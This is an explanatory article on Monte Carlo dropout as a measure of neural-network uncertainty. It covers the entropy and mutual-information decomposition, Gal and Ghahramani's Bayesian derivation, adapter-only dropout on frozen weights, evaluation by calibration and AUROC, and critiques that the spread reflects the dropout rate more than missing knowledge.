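# Monte Carlo dropout as a measure of model uncertainty in large models, and what it misses when most weights stay fixed

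## How repeated runs with dropout give an uncertainty score

Monte Carlo (MC) dropout estimates how uncertain a neural network is about a single prediction. A neural network is a mathematical function built from layers of simple units. Its behaviour depends on many numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. MC dropout runs a trained network many times on the same input, each time setting a different random selection of units to zero. The uncertainty score is the amount by which the outputs differ between runs. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) named the method and developed its theory in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*.

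A classifier sorts inputs into categories and gives each category a probability. Its last step, the softmax, produces these probabilities by turning raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and users often read the largest as the network's confidence. Gal and Ghahramani argue that this reading fails for inputs unlike the training data. The network has learned a single function that extends beyond the training examples, and the softmax can return a probability near 1 there without any data to support it. Confident errors also occur on ordinary test images. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows a test photograph that EfficientNet, an image classifier, wrongly labeled "stone wall" with a stated certainty of 87.63%.

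### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili would give even odds both on whether the coin will land on heads or tails and on whether the word means "head" or "tail". They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of study would tell them how the coin will land.

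A predicted probability of one half can mean that the outcome is random, like a coin toss, or that the model hasn't learned enough to predict it. If the system must answer at once, the difference may not matter, since the odds are the same either way. It matters when the system can pass the case to a person or choose which examples to have labelled next, since labelling more examples with random outcomes is wasted effort.

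The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how one sets up the problem. If a classifier receives one measurement of each object, two classes may overlap, and the resulting uncertainty counts as aleatoric. A second measurement may separate the classes and so remove that uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the division a modelling convention and warn against treating it as a property of the data.

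Epistemic uncertainty includes doubt about whether the chosen type of model can represent the truth and doubt about whether training found the best version of that model from a limited set of examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call the first "model uncertainty" and the second "approximation uncertainty", whereas Gal and Ghahramani use "model uncertainty" for doubt about the weights. MC dropout keeps the same architecture in every run, so at best it captures doubt about the weights.

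### From dropout to repeated passes

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 as a training technique to reduce overfitting, which happens when a network fits accidents of its training examples that do not recur elsewhere. For each training example, dropout independently sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability p, the dropout rate. The pattern of zeros is called the mask. With p = 0.1, dropout sets about 100 units in a layer of 1,000 to zero, and the set changes from one example to the next. A prediction that depends on one particular combination of units will often fail when some of them are missing, so training favours weights that work with many combinations.

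In ordinary use, engineers switch dropout off once training ends. They scale the weights by 1 − p to make up for the larger number of active units, and the network then gives one fixed answer per input. Gal and Ghahramani leave dropout on instead. The procedure is short:

1. Keep the dropout layers active at inference, with the rate used in training.
2. Run the same input T times, with a fresh random mask each time. Each run is a stochastic pass.
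3. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
4. Measure how far the T outputs disagree to get the uncertainty score.

For a network that predicts a quantity, the natural measure of disagreement is the variance of the T outputs. Gal and Ghahramani add a constant to this variance for the noise in the observations. The constant is the same for every input, so any difference in uncertainty between two inputs comes from the spread between passes. They tested the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, using networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units each and dropout rates of 0.1 or 0.2. They trained the networks on the earlier part of the record and had them predict values well beyond it. Far from the data, the network with dropout switched off predicted an absurd value with no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout also predicted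 an absurd value, but the wide spread around it gave a reader reason to distrust the prediction.

The number of passes needed depends on the quantity being estimated. The sampling error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, T, so going from 50 passes to 500 cuts the error by a factor of about three but takes ten times the computation. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes in its tests on binary classifiers and found no significant change in the results with 50 or 500. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, so that the waiting time does not grow. This requires hardware with room for T copies of the work, which is a restriction for a model that already fills the machines it runs on.

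### Measuring disagreement in bits

For a classifier, each pass gives a list of probabilities, and the usual way to measure uncertainty in such a list is its entropy:

H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where the sum runs over the classes c. The unit is the bit. Two equally likely classes give 1 bit, a certain outcome gives 0, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives about 0.08.

One can apply this formula at two points. Taking the entropy of the averaged prediction gives the total uncertainty. Taking the entropy of each pass separately, and then averaging those T numbers, gives the uncertainty that is present within a typical pass. The total is never smaller than the average over passes, and the gap between them is the mutual information score:

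total entropy = average entropy of the single passes + mutual information.

The average entropy of the passes is usually taken as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information is also called BALD, for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement", after a method for choosing which examples to label. The table shows how it behaves for three inputs to a two-class network. In each row, the passes alternate between the two values given, and the last three columns are in bits.

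| Probability of class A in successive passes | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 … | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 … | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 … | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The averaged prediction is the same in all three rows, so it can't distinguish the inputs. A steady 0.5 is like the coin, since every version of the network gives even odds and the mutual information is zero. When the passes alternate between 0.99 and 0.01, each version makes a confident prediction but the versions disagree, as people guessing at "kichwa" might. Nearly all of the total uncertainty is then epistemic.

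When the probability alternates between 0.6 and 0.4, the likelier class changes between passes just as often, but the score is only 0.03. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Wimmer and colleagues showed mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when each prediction spreads its probability across the classes but the predictions still differ. Some researchers therefore compare the passes pair by pair. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is about 3.2 bits for the input whose predictions alternate between 0.99 and 0.01. However, this divergence has no upper limit, and a single pass that puts almost no probability on some class can dominate the average. Mutual information is steadier because it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, and it remains the standard choice.

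The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" also make sense only if the network's own probabilities are somewhat trustworthy. Suppose a network returns 0.5 in every pass for the Swahili question because nothing in its training bears on Swahili. Under the formula, the whole bit counts as aleatoric uncertainty, although a dictionary would remove it. Mutual information detects ignorance only where ignorance makes the passes differ. The Bayesian justification of the method is meant to show that random masks should produce such differences where the network is ignorant.

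### Language models and other sources of variation

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the decomposition above applies directly to each step, with tens of thousands of classes instead of two. A multiple-choice question with one-letter answers may take only one step. Longer answers, unlike image labels, can express the same thing in different tokens, such as "10 cents" and "$0.10", so differences in wording between passes raise the score even when the facts are the same.

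Language models also produce varied answers without dropout, because most chat systems pick each token at random according to its probability. This variation is easy to confuse with the variation that dropout causes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, sorts the methods by what changes between repeated runs: nothing, the sampled output, the input (through paraphrases, for example), or the parameters (weights). It puts MC dropout in the last group. Ten answers sampled from one fixed network show how broad that network's output distribution is, whereas ten passes with dropout produce ten output distributions, all of which are needed to calculate the mutual information score.

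The survey also records a dispute about vocabulary. Several authors, among them Beigi and colleagues and Kirchhof and colleagues, reject the classical division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for language models, or at least its Bayesian form. The ambiguity in a vague user request, for example, is aleatoric because more training data of the same kind would not remove it, but it looks epistemic because one clarifying question would. Kirchhof and colleagues propose instead to discuss underspecified requests, what a system can learn by asking, and how it should express doubt in its output. Liang and colleagues set the division aside and define uncertainty as the spread of a model's predictions. Anyone with T sets of probabilities can still compute the decomposition, but the dispute puts the name of its second term in doubt. For a classifier with a fixed set of inputs and labels, the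 old names still have a clear meaning, and much of the work on MC dropout relies on them.

Dropout is one of several ways to vary the parameters. The best-known alternative is the deep ensemble, which consists of several networks of the same design, each trained separately from a different random starting point. The same formulas give the networks' average prediction and measure their disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, citing several independent benchmarks, and rate MC dropout a level below them both for calibration and for recognising unfamiliar inputs. These ratings are qualitative and draw on studies with different datasets and architectures. An ensemble of five networks, a common number, requires five training runs and five sets of stored weights, whereas MC dropout needs one of each. Almost no one can train a model five times when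 each run takes months.

### Frozen weights, adapters and the place of the mask

Few users of a large model train all of it. They start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it, that is, train it further on a narrower task, and often they leave the pretrained weights exactly as they were. Such weights are frozen. The most common way to adapt a model around frozen weights is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which adds a small trained correction to selected weight matrices. If W is a frozen matrix and x the vector that enters it, the layer computes

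Wx + BAx

in place of Wx. Fine-tuning changes only A and B, two narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension r is the rank of the adapter.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 adapter for it holds only 65,536, or 0.39% as many, split equally between A (8 by 4,096) and B (4,096 by 8). The rank also limits what the adapter can respond to. The matrix A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 8, so any change in x that leaves those 8 numbers the same has no effect on the correction.

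Papers that report "MC dropout" don't all apply the random mask in the same place. Gal and Ghahramani analyse dropout applied before every weight layer, which introduces randomness throughout the network. Adapter-only dropout masks only the adapter path, for example the vector that enters A. The layer then computes Wx + BA(m ⊙ x), where m is the mask and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. W is the same in every pass, but x is the same only in the first layer that has an adapter, because the inputs to later layers already carry the random effects of earlier adapters. A third option applies a single mask just before the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation of the input into class scores.

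The amount of computation depends on where dropout is applied. With dropout throughout the network, or in adapters at many depths, each pass repeats nearly the whole computation. If dropout is applied only just before the last layer, the earlier layers give the same output every time, so one can compute that output once, store it, and rerun only the last layer. Even 200 passes then add little computation.

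Implementations of Monte Carlo dropout differ in which units or weights change between passes. These form the stochastic subset, which may range from most of the network to a fraction of a percent of it. The formulas for entropy and mutual information do not depend on the size of this subset, so a reader cannot tell from the score in bits alone whether the masks fell on every layer or only one. The score also leaves out uncertainty about the frozen weights, except to the extent that the random part happens to reflect it.

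### How such a score is judged

No dataset includes the true uncertainty of each input, so researchers test an uncertainty score against something they can observe. They commonly use four tests, which do not all measure the same thing.

Calibration compares a network's confidence with its accuracy. If a network answers 100 questions with an average confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right, the gap is 0.1. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of this gap across bins of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. It depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer, so a confident mistake raises the NLL far more than a low-confidence one.

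ECE and NLL are both computed from the averaged prediction. The steady input, with 0.5 in every pass, and the split input, which alternates between 0.99 and 0.01, both average 0.5. They therefore fall into the same calibration bin and have the same NLL of 1 bit, whatever the right answer is, even though their mutual information is 0 and 0.92 respectively. Disagreement affects these measures only through the averaging. For the split input, a single pass would have an NLL of about 3.3 bits on average, against 1 bit for the mean of the passes. MC dropout can thus improve ECE and NLL by softening overconfident predictions, even if the disagreement doesn't help identify which inputs the network has failed to learn. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by one number fitted on held-out data, often improves calibration as well, without using disagreement.

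To test the disagreement between runs itself, one has to use it as a score and check whether wrong answers receive higher uncertainty than right ones. The usual summary of this ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An uninformative score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Liang and colleagues point out that good calibration does not guarantee good ranking, because a constant confidence equal to the network's overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero but cannot rank answers. Of the 159 papers in their survey, 146 evaluate uncertainty against the correctness of answers, and 81 of those report only ranking measures.

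Ranking errors is still an imperfect test of epistemic uncertainty. A network with a perfect model of a fair coin will be wrong on about half the tosses, and an epistemic uncertainty score that is correctly zero will flag none of those errors. On noisy data, total entropy may rank errors better than mutual information for this reason alone.

Detecting shifted inputs is a more direct test of epistemic uncertainty. A network has had no chance to learn about unfamiliar inputs, so a good epistemic score should be high on them. Researchers mix ordinary test inputs with inputs from elsewhere, such as photographs of house numbers for a network trained on animals and vehicles, and use AUROC to measure how well the score separates the two. A related test corrupts the inputs with increasing blur or noise and checks whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that calibration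 on ordinary inputs is a poor predictor of behaviour under such a shift, and recommend comparing methods that use equal amounts of computation. The baseline that needs the least computation is the largest softmax probability from a single run with dropout off. If T stochastic passes do not separate the inputs better than this baseline, the extra passes have no benefit for this purpose.

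## The case that dropout samples from a distribution over weights

Gal and Ghahramani argue that training with dropout fits an approximate probability distribution over the network's weights, and that each random mask at inference draws one set of weights from it. On this view, predictions vary between forward passes because several sets of weights are compatible with the data, so the predictions should vary most where the data don't determine the answer.

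### From a prior to a dropout mask

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, p(ω), which is a probability distribution over the weights ω before the network has seen any data. Gal and Ghahramani use a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Its width depends on a length-scale l, which the user chooses. A short length-scale allows larger weights, and so functions that change quickly. The likelihood, p(Y | X, ω), is the probability of the observed outputs Y given the inputs X and one particular set of weights. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the training data:

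p(ω | X, Y) = p(Y | X, ω) p(ω) / p(Y | X).

The prediction for a new input is an average over all possible settings of the weights, with each setting's prediction counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Plausible settings agree on inputs where the data determine the answer, but may differ on others, and the spread of their predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. Computing the posterior requires the denominator of Bayes' rule, known as the evidence, which is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. No one can compute this integral for a realistic network.

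Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(ω), and adjusts its parameters to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. Gal and Ghahramani choose a family of distributions that reproduces dropout. For a layer with weight matrix W, they set

W = M · diag(z),

where M is a matrix of adjustable numbers and each entry of z is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Column j of M holds the weights that multiply unit j, so z_j = 0 removes them all together, which has the same effect as setting the unit to zero. With a dropout rate of 0.1, a weight whose entry in M is 2 takes the value 2 in about nine passes out of ten and 0 in the rest.

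The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from the posterior. One cannot compute it directly, because it contains the evidence, but there is a way round:

log p(Y | X) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior),

L(q) = average over q of log p(Y | X, ω) − KL(q ‖ prior).

The left side of the first line is the same for every q, so raising L(q) brings q closer to the posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so L(q) can't exceed the log evidence, which is why statisticians call L(q) the evidence lower bound.

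Both terms of L(q) have a counterpart in ordinary dropout training. The first term is larger when the weights fit the data. Gal and Ghahramani estimate it with one random draw of z for each training example. Such a draw is a dropout mask, so the term becomes the usual training loss with dropout on. The second term penalises distance from the prior. It reduces approximately to (1 − p)l²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of M, which is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. After rescaling, maximising the bound amounts to minimising

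(1/N) Σ loss(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ‖M‖², with λ = (1 − p)l² / (2Nτ).

Here N is the number of training examples and τ is the precision, the inverse of the output noise variance. (Gal and Ghahramani write p for the probability of keeping a unit, so their formula has p where this one has 1 − p.) Training a network with dropout and weight decay therefore fits q, whose parameters M are the trained weights. Each new mask at inference draws a sample from q. Averaging T passes approximates the Bayesian prediction, with q in place of the posterior.

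### What the derivation assumes

The formula for λ links quantities that engineers usually set separately. With p = 0.1, l = 1 and τ = 1, λ should be 0.00045 for 1,000 training examples and 0.0000045 for 100,000, because the prior enters the bound once while every example adds a term to the fit. An engineer who keeps λ at 0.00045 for the larger dataset still gets a working network, but the formula then describes a different model, with a noise variance 100 times larger or a length-scale ten times longer. For classification, Gal and Ghahramani fix τ at 1, so only the length-scale can change.

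The formula also includes the dropout rate p, which the user picks and the derivation takes as given, while training adjusts M. Critics have therefore used problems with known answers to test whether the spread in predictions between passes reflects the data or the choice of p.

The weight-decay term rests on a further approximation. Gal and Ghahramani treat the two possible values of a weight as the centres of two very narrow Gaussians of width σ. Their formula for the KL term holds for layers with many units and for small σ, but the term grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero. They avoid the problem by fixing σ at the limit of numerical precision, for example 10⁻³³, which turns the growing part into a constant that doesn't affect training. That constant makes the divergence between q and the posterior enormous for every choice of M. Training finds the best member of the family, but the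 derivation doesn't show that this member is close to the posterior.

The theory also requires dropout before every weight layer. Gal and Ghahramani note that applying dropout before only some layers makes those layers Bayesian and leaves the others with a single best estimate of their weights. A network with mostly frozen weights is an extreme case of this mixture. They acknowledge that engineers rarely put dropout before every layer, because ordinary dropout after convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, tended to give worse results.

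Gal and Ghahramani describe a dropout network as "mathematically equivalent" to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one feeds the output of one process into the next. The equivalence is between two training objectives, so it does not guarantee that the resulting uncertainty is the right size. They write in their appendix that the dropout model "is not calibrated". A standard deviation of 5 may be very high for one network and low for another, so they suggest ranking each new input's uncertainty against the values for the training set.

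A separate problem is that MC dropout explores the neighbourhood of one solution, whereas separately trained networks reach quite different ones. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute this finding to Fort and colleagues. It is compatible with Gal and Ghahramani's description of q as "highly multi-modal", by which they mean that q has a separate peak for each mask. All these peaks come from the same matrices M, so they can still lie close to a single trained solution.

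### The original experiments

One result of the carbon dioxide experiment favours the Bayesian reading. In networks with tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, a dropout rate of 0.1 at first produced less spread than a rate of 0.2, but by the end of training Gal and Ghahramani could hardly tell the two apart. The type of unit mattered more, since far from the data the spread stayed bounded with tanh units but kept growing with rectified linear units, whose output has no upper limit.

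They also rotated an image of a handwritten 1 in steps and passed each of the 12 resulting images 100 times through LeNet, a small convolutional network. LeNet labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. For the images it labelled 5, the softmax output varied greatly between passes, which would justify asking a person for the label. However, the network had dropout only before its last layer, whereas the theory requires it before every weight layer.

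The main numerical comparison covered ten regression datasets with between 308 and 515,345 examples. Dropout networks had a higher average test log-likelihood than two other approximate Bayesian methods on all ten. Log-likelihood improves with more accurate predictions as well as with more suitable uncertainty. On Boston house prices, training without dropout lowered the log-likelihood from −2.46 to −2.59 and raised the typical error from 2.97 to 3.07, so at least some of dropout's advantage there may have come from better predictions.

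Their last test used a simulated agent that learned to collect rewards in a two-dimensional world. The agent chose each action from a single stochastic pass, so it explored more when its estimates were uncertain. It reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, while an agent with a standard rule for random exploration took 175 batches. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which Gal and Ghahramani attribute to its still making random moves. With an exact posterior, such moves should become rarer as the agent gains experience.

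### Noise and ignorance in images

If the passes sample from something like a posterior, their disagreement should shrink with more training data and grow on unfamiliar inputs. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, tested both predictions on networks that estimate the distance to each pixel in a photograph or classify each pixel as, for example, road or building. They used 50 passes and a dropout rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer.

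Their method also estimates aleatoric uncertainty separately for each pixel. For distances, the network has a second output, the noise variance σ² that it expects at that pixel. In the simplest version, the training loss for a pixel is

½ (error² / σ²) + ½ log σ².

Predicting more noise reduces the penalty for a large error, but the logarithm penalises predicting noise everywhere. The total variance of a prediction is the variance of the 50 distance estimates (the epistemic part) plus the average of the 50 predicted noise variances (the aleatoric part). For pixel classes, the aleatoric score was the entropy and the epistemic score was the variance of the raw class scores.

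They trained on a quarter, half or all of two outdoor datasets, Make3D and CamVid, then tested on the same kind of image and on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. The scales differ between the two tasks, so numbers are comparable only within a task.

| Task | Training data | Test data | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Distance | Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
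| Distance | All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Distance | All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Pixel classes | Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Pixel classes | Half of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| Pixel classes | All of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Pixel classes | All of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Both predictions held. With the dropout rate unchanged, training on four times as much data cut the epistemic score by almost two thirds for distances and by about a third for pixel classes, and indoor scenes raised the score in both tasks. This is the best early evidence that the spread between passes depends on what a network has learned as well as on the dropout rate.

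The two kinds of uncertainty were less cleanly separated. In the pixel-class task, aleatoric uncertainty more than doubled on unfamiliar images, from 0.111 to 0.264, although Kendall and Gal conclude that it does not increase on such images. When they modelled only one kind at a time, the two scores also ranked pixels by reliability in much the same way. They infer that each kind partly compensates when the other is not modelled.

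### What the passes cost

MC dropout avoids the extra training runs of an ensemble, and it works without retraining on a network already trained with dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg note that another widely used variational method, which gives every weight its own mean and variance, doubles the number of parameters to train.

Running many dropout passes slows inference. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds for one pass over a 640 by 480 image. Limited memory made it hard to run the passes in parallel, so 50 passes often took 50 times as long, or about 7.5 seconds.

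How many passes a stable estimate needs depends on whether one wants the average prediction or the spread. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, give formulas for both. If single passes have variance v, the average of T passes has a sampling variance of v/T. The estimate of v itself has a sampling variance of

(1/T) (m₄ − v² (T − 3)/(T − 1)),

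where m₄ is the fourth central moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. For outputs that follow a bell curve, m₄ = 3v², and the typical relative error of the estimated variance is √(2/(T − 1)). The table gives the resulting errors.

| Passes | Error of the average, as a share of the standard deviation between passes | Error of the estimated variance, as a share of the true variance |
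|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 47% |
| 50 | 14% | 20% |
| 100 | 10% | 14% |
| 200 | 7% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 4% |

Ten passes may be enough for a usable average, but they give only a rough uncertainty score. The outputs can also be far from a bell curve. Suppose the output jumps to a different value in one pass out of 100, when the mask removes an important unit. Then m₄ is about 98v², and even 100 passes leave an error of nearly 100% in the estimated variance.

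Pim and Pryer propose reducing the computation with multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines many estimates from a few passes each with a few estimates from many passes each, and reuses masks between them. They report gains over ordinary MC dropout for the same amount of computation. But if the passes are independent, pooling them all already gives the most precise unbiased estimates of the mean and variance. A multilevel scheme can then only beat a less efficient baseline, such as one that computes variances in small groups and averages them. Extra passes also remove only sampling error, so as their number grows, the estimate converges to the spread of q, whether or not q resembles the posterior.

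### Deferring uncertain predictions to a teacher

The more recent *Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) uses the score for a practical decision in knowledge tracing, which means predicting from a student's past answers whether the student will get the next question right. The data came from Eedi, an online mathematics platform that employs several of the researchers. They trained three small models, with 1.2 to 3.3 million parameters, on about 1.2 million answers from 11,994 students and tested them on 1,493 other students. Each prediction used 100 stochastic passes.

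The models were right about 72% of the time across all predictions. The researchers ranked the predictions by the variance between passes and deferred the most uncertain 20%, which a teacher would handle in practice. Accuracy on the rest rose by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The error rate among the deferred predictions was 1.45 to 1.60 times the rate among those kept. At a ratio of 1.5, roughly 38% of the deferred predictions and 25% of the others would be wrong. Deferring by the uncertainty of item response theory, a standard statistical model of student ability and question difficulty, improved the ranking of right over wrong answers only about a fifth as much as deferring by MC dropout.

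Some of this gain could occur even if the masks carried no information about model uncertainty. Random noise of a fixed size in a model's raw score moves a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0.9. Ranking by variance would then tend to select predictions near 0.5, where any reasonable classifier makes most of its mistakes. Ranking by the confidence from a single pass would select them too. Mitton and colleagues did not test that baseline or a deep ensemble, and they leave both comparisons to future work.

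Mitton and colleagues make a stronger claim about the mutual information score, that the part of it simpler measures cannot recover is the model's own epistemic uncertainty. They tried to predict the score from question difficulty, student ability, the uncertainty of the item response model, and whether the student's first 30 questions had covered the same material. Linear regression left 96 to 99% of the variation unexplained, and a random forest, which can capture more complicated relationships, left 77 to 90%.

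That conclusion doesn't follow, because the features wouldn't explain noise either. Sampling error is probably a minor source of noise. With 100 passes and roughly bell-shaped outputs, it would make up about 9% of the variation if the standard deviation of the true scores were half their mean, and about a third if it were a fifth of their mean. The features are also limited. They left 60 to 64% of the total entropy unexplained as well, although total entropy includes aleatoric uncertainty. None of them measures how many training answers the model had seen for a given question, which would measure missing data more directly.

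The deferral results show that the variance between passes isn't pure noise, since random deferral would give an error ratio of 1, but they do not show that the unexplained part of the mutual information score helps to find errors. One could test this by removing the part of the score that the features and the single-pass confidence predict, then checking whether the remainder still ranks wrong answers above right ones. One could also retrain the models from a different random seed. Scores that reflect gaps in the data, rather than accidents of training, should be similar in the new models. Mitton and colleagues trained each model from a single seed, so their results cannot distinguish the two.

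## The case that disagreement reflects the dropout rate, not missing knowledge

Ian Osband, a reinforcement-learning researcher, objected in a 2016 workshop paper that the spread between dropout passes does not shrink as data accumulate, whereas the spread of a posterior does. Later critics have complained that the scale of the scores is arbitrary, because it depends on the dropout rate the user picked, and that the ranking is wrong, because familiar inputs can score as high as unfamiliar ones. Multiplying every score by a suitable constant would correct the scale but not the ranking.

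### A spread that more data need not reduce

A network with a single weight shows the problem with the scale. Suppose the input is always 1, the output is the weight times the input, and training gives the weight the value 2. Most current software divides each unit that the mask keeps by 1 − p, so the average output stays at 2. The variance between passes is then

p/(1 − p) × 2² ≈ 0.44 for p = 0.1.

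The formula does not contain the number of training examples. If each observation has noise variance 1 and the prior is very wide, the exact posterior variance after N observations is 1/N. The last column of the table gives the dropout rate at which the two variances would match.

| Observations | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance at p = 0.1 | Rate needed to match the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
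| 10 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.44 | 0.025% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.44 | 0.0025% |

With 10 observations, dropout overstates the variance by a factor of about four. With 10,000, the factor is over 4,000.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) corrects a derivation in the 2016 paper and extends the argument to a linear network with d units that estimates the mean of some data. Without weight decay, the standard deviation between passes, as a share of the average prediction, is √(p/(d(1 − p))). At a dropout rate p of 0.1, this is a third for one unit and about 1% for 1,000 units. The data affect the result only through their mean, so ten observations and ten million with the same mean give the same spread.

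They also prove that, for any architecture, copying every training example any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises an average loss, which duplicates do not alter, so it arrives at the same weights. The proof holds the weight-decay penalty constant. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty becomes weaker as the dataset grows, but this does not shrink the spread, at least in the linear network, where a weaker penalty allows larger weights and so a slightly larger spread.

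The consequences are clearest for an agent that chooses each action from one stochastic pass. Osband and colleagues consider a choice between two slot machines, one of which pays out slightly more often. However long the agent plays, some masks will remove the units that favour the better machine, so the agent's chance of choosing the worse one never falls to zero. Its losses grow in proportion to the number of plays, whereas with a reasonable posterior they would grow only logarithmically. Osband and colleagues call their lower bound on the losses very conservative, but the mechanism fits the behaviour of Gal and Ghahramani's own agent, which kept making random moves and stopped improving.

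Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, tested the linear theory experimentally. They trained a network of 500 weights on 3,200 numbers with a mean of 10, once with a standard deviation of 1 and once with 10. With a wide prior and known noise, the exact posterior variance of the mean would be about 0.0003 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

| Dropout rate | Variance predicted by theory | Measured, low-noise data | Measured, high-noise data |
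|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

The measured variance more than tripled when the dropout rate rose from 0.2 to 0.5, but it grew by at most 31% when the noise variance was made 100 times larger. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the gap between theory and measurement to sampling noise. But the sampling error is tiny with a million passes, so the excess more likely comes from weights that training left slightly unequal.

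Despite these results, the spread can respond to data. Osband and colleagues call their duplication result "somewhat contrived", and real datasets grow by adding new examples, which can change the trained weights. Kendall and Gal's epistemic scores did fall with more data at a fixed dropout rate. In a simple statistical model with a fixed number of parameters, four times as much data would cut the posterior variance by about three quarters, a larger drop than Kendall and Gal saw in either task. No one knows the exact posterior for their networks, so the smaller drops may be right, but nothing in dropout training ensures that they are.

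### Learning the dropout rate

Defenders of the method reply that the user should not fix the dropout rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) accept much of the criticism in *Concrete Dropout*. They call the behaviour at a fixed rate a "degeneracy", because the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and fitting the data also depends on those weights. They add that the rate must fall to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity.

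Their solution is to train the rate together with the weights, using the variational objective from which Gal and Ghahramani derived the method. When p can change, the divergence from the prior contributes an extra term for each layer,

−(K/N) H(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

where K is the number of units that feed the layer and N is the number of training examples. H(p) is largest at p = 0.5, so minimising this term pushes the rate towards one half, more strongly in wide layers. The rest of the objective rewards a good fit, which random masks disturb, and so pushes the rate towards zero. As N grows, the fit dominates.

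Gradient-based training cannot directly adjust p, the probability that dropout turns a unit off, because the on/off switch jumps between 0 and 1. Gal and colleagues replace the switch with a number between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with p, computed from p and a random number u drawn evenly between 0 and 1. For p = 0.1, the unit is almost entirely off when u is well above 0.9 and almost entirely on when u is well below it, so the result is close to ordinary dropout.

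They tested this on a straight line with added noise, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 training points, and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. As the data increased, epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated standard deviation of the noise approached its true value of 1. On images of handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers fell to zero once the training set was large enough, but those in later layers did not. An agent that learned to balance a pendulum became less uncertain as it gathered experience, and it matched the reward of an earlier agent with a fixed rate of 0.1.

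Learning the dropout rate lets the spread shrink with more data, but that doesn't show that it shrinks by the right amount. In the straight-line experiment, Gal and colleagues had a true value for the noise but no exact posterior to compare with the epistemic part. Osband and colleagues note in a footnote that a learned rate improves the approximation in the limit of unlimited data, but doesn't guarantee the size of the approximation's error or how quickly it falls. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) attributes the original problem to both the fixed rate and the fixed width of the narrow distributions around each weight value, and learning the rate leaves that width fixed.

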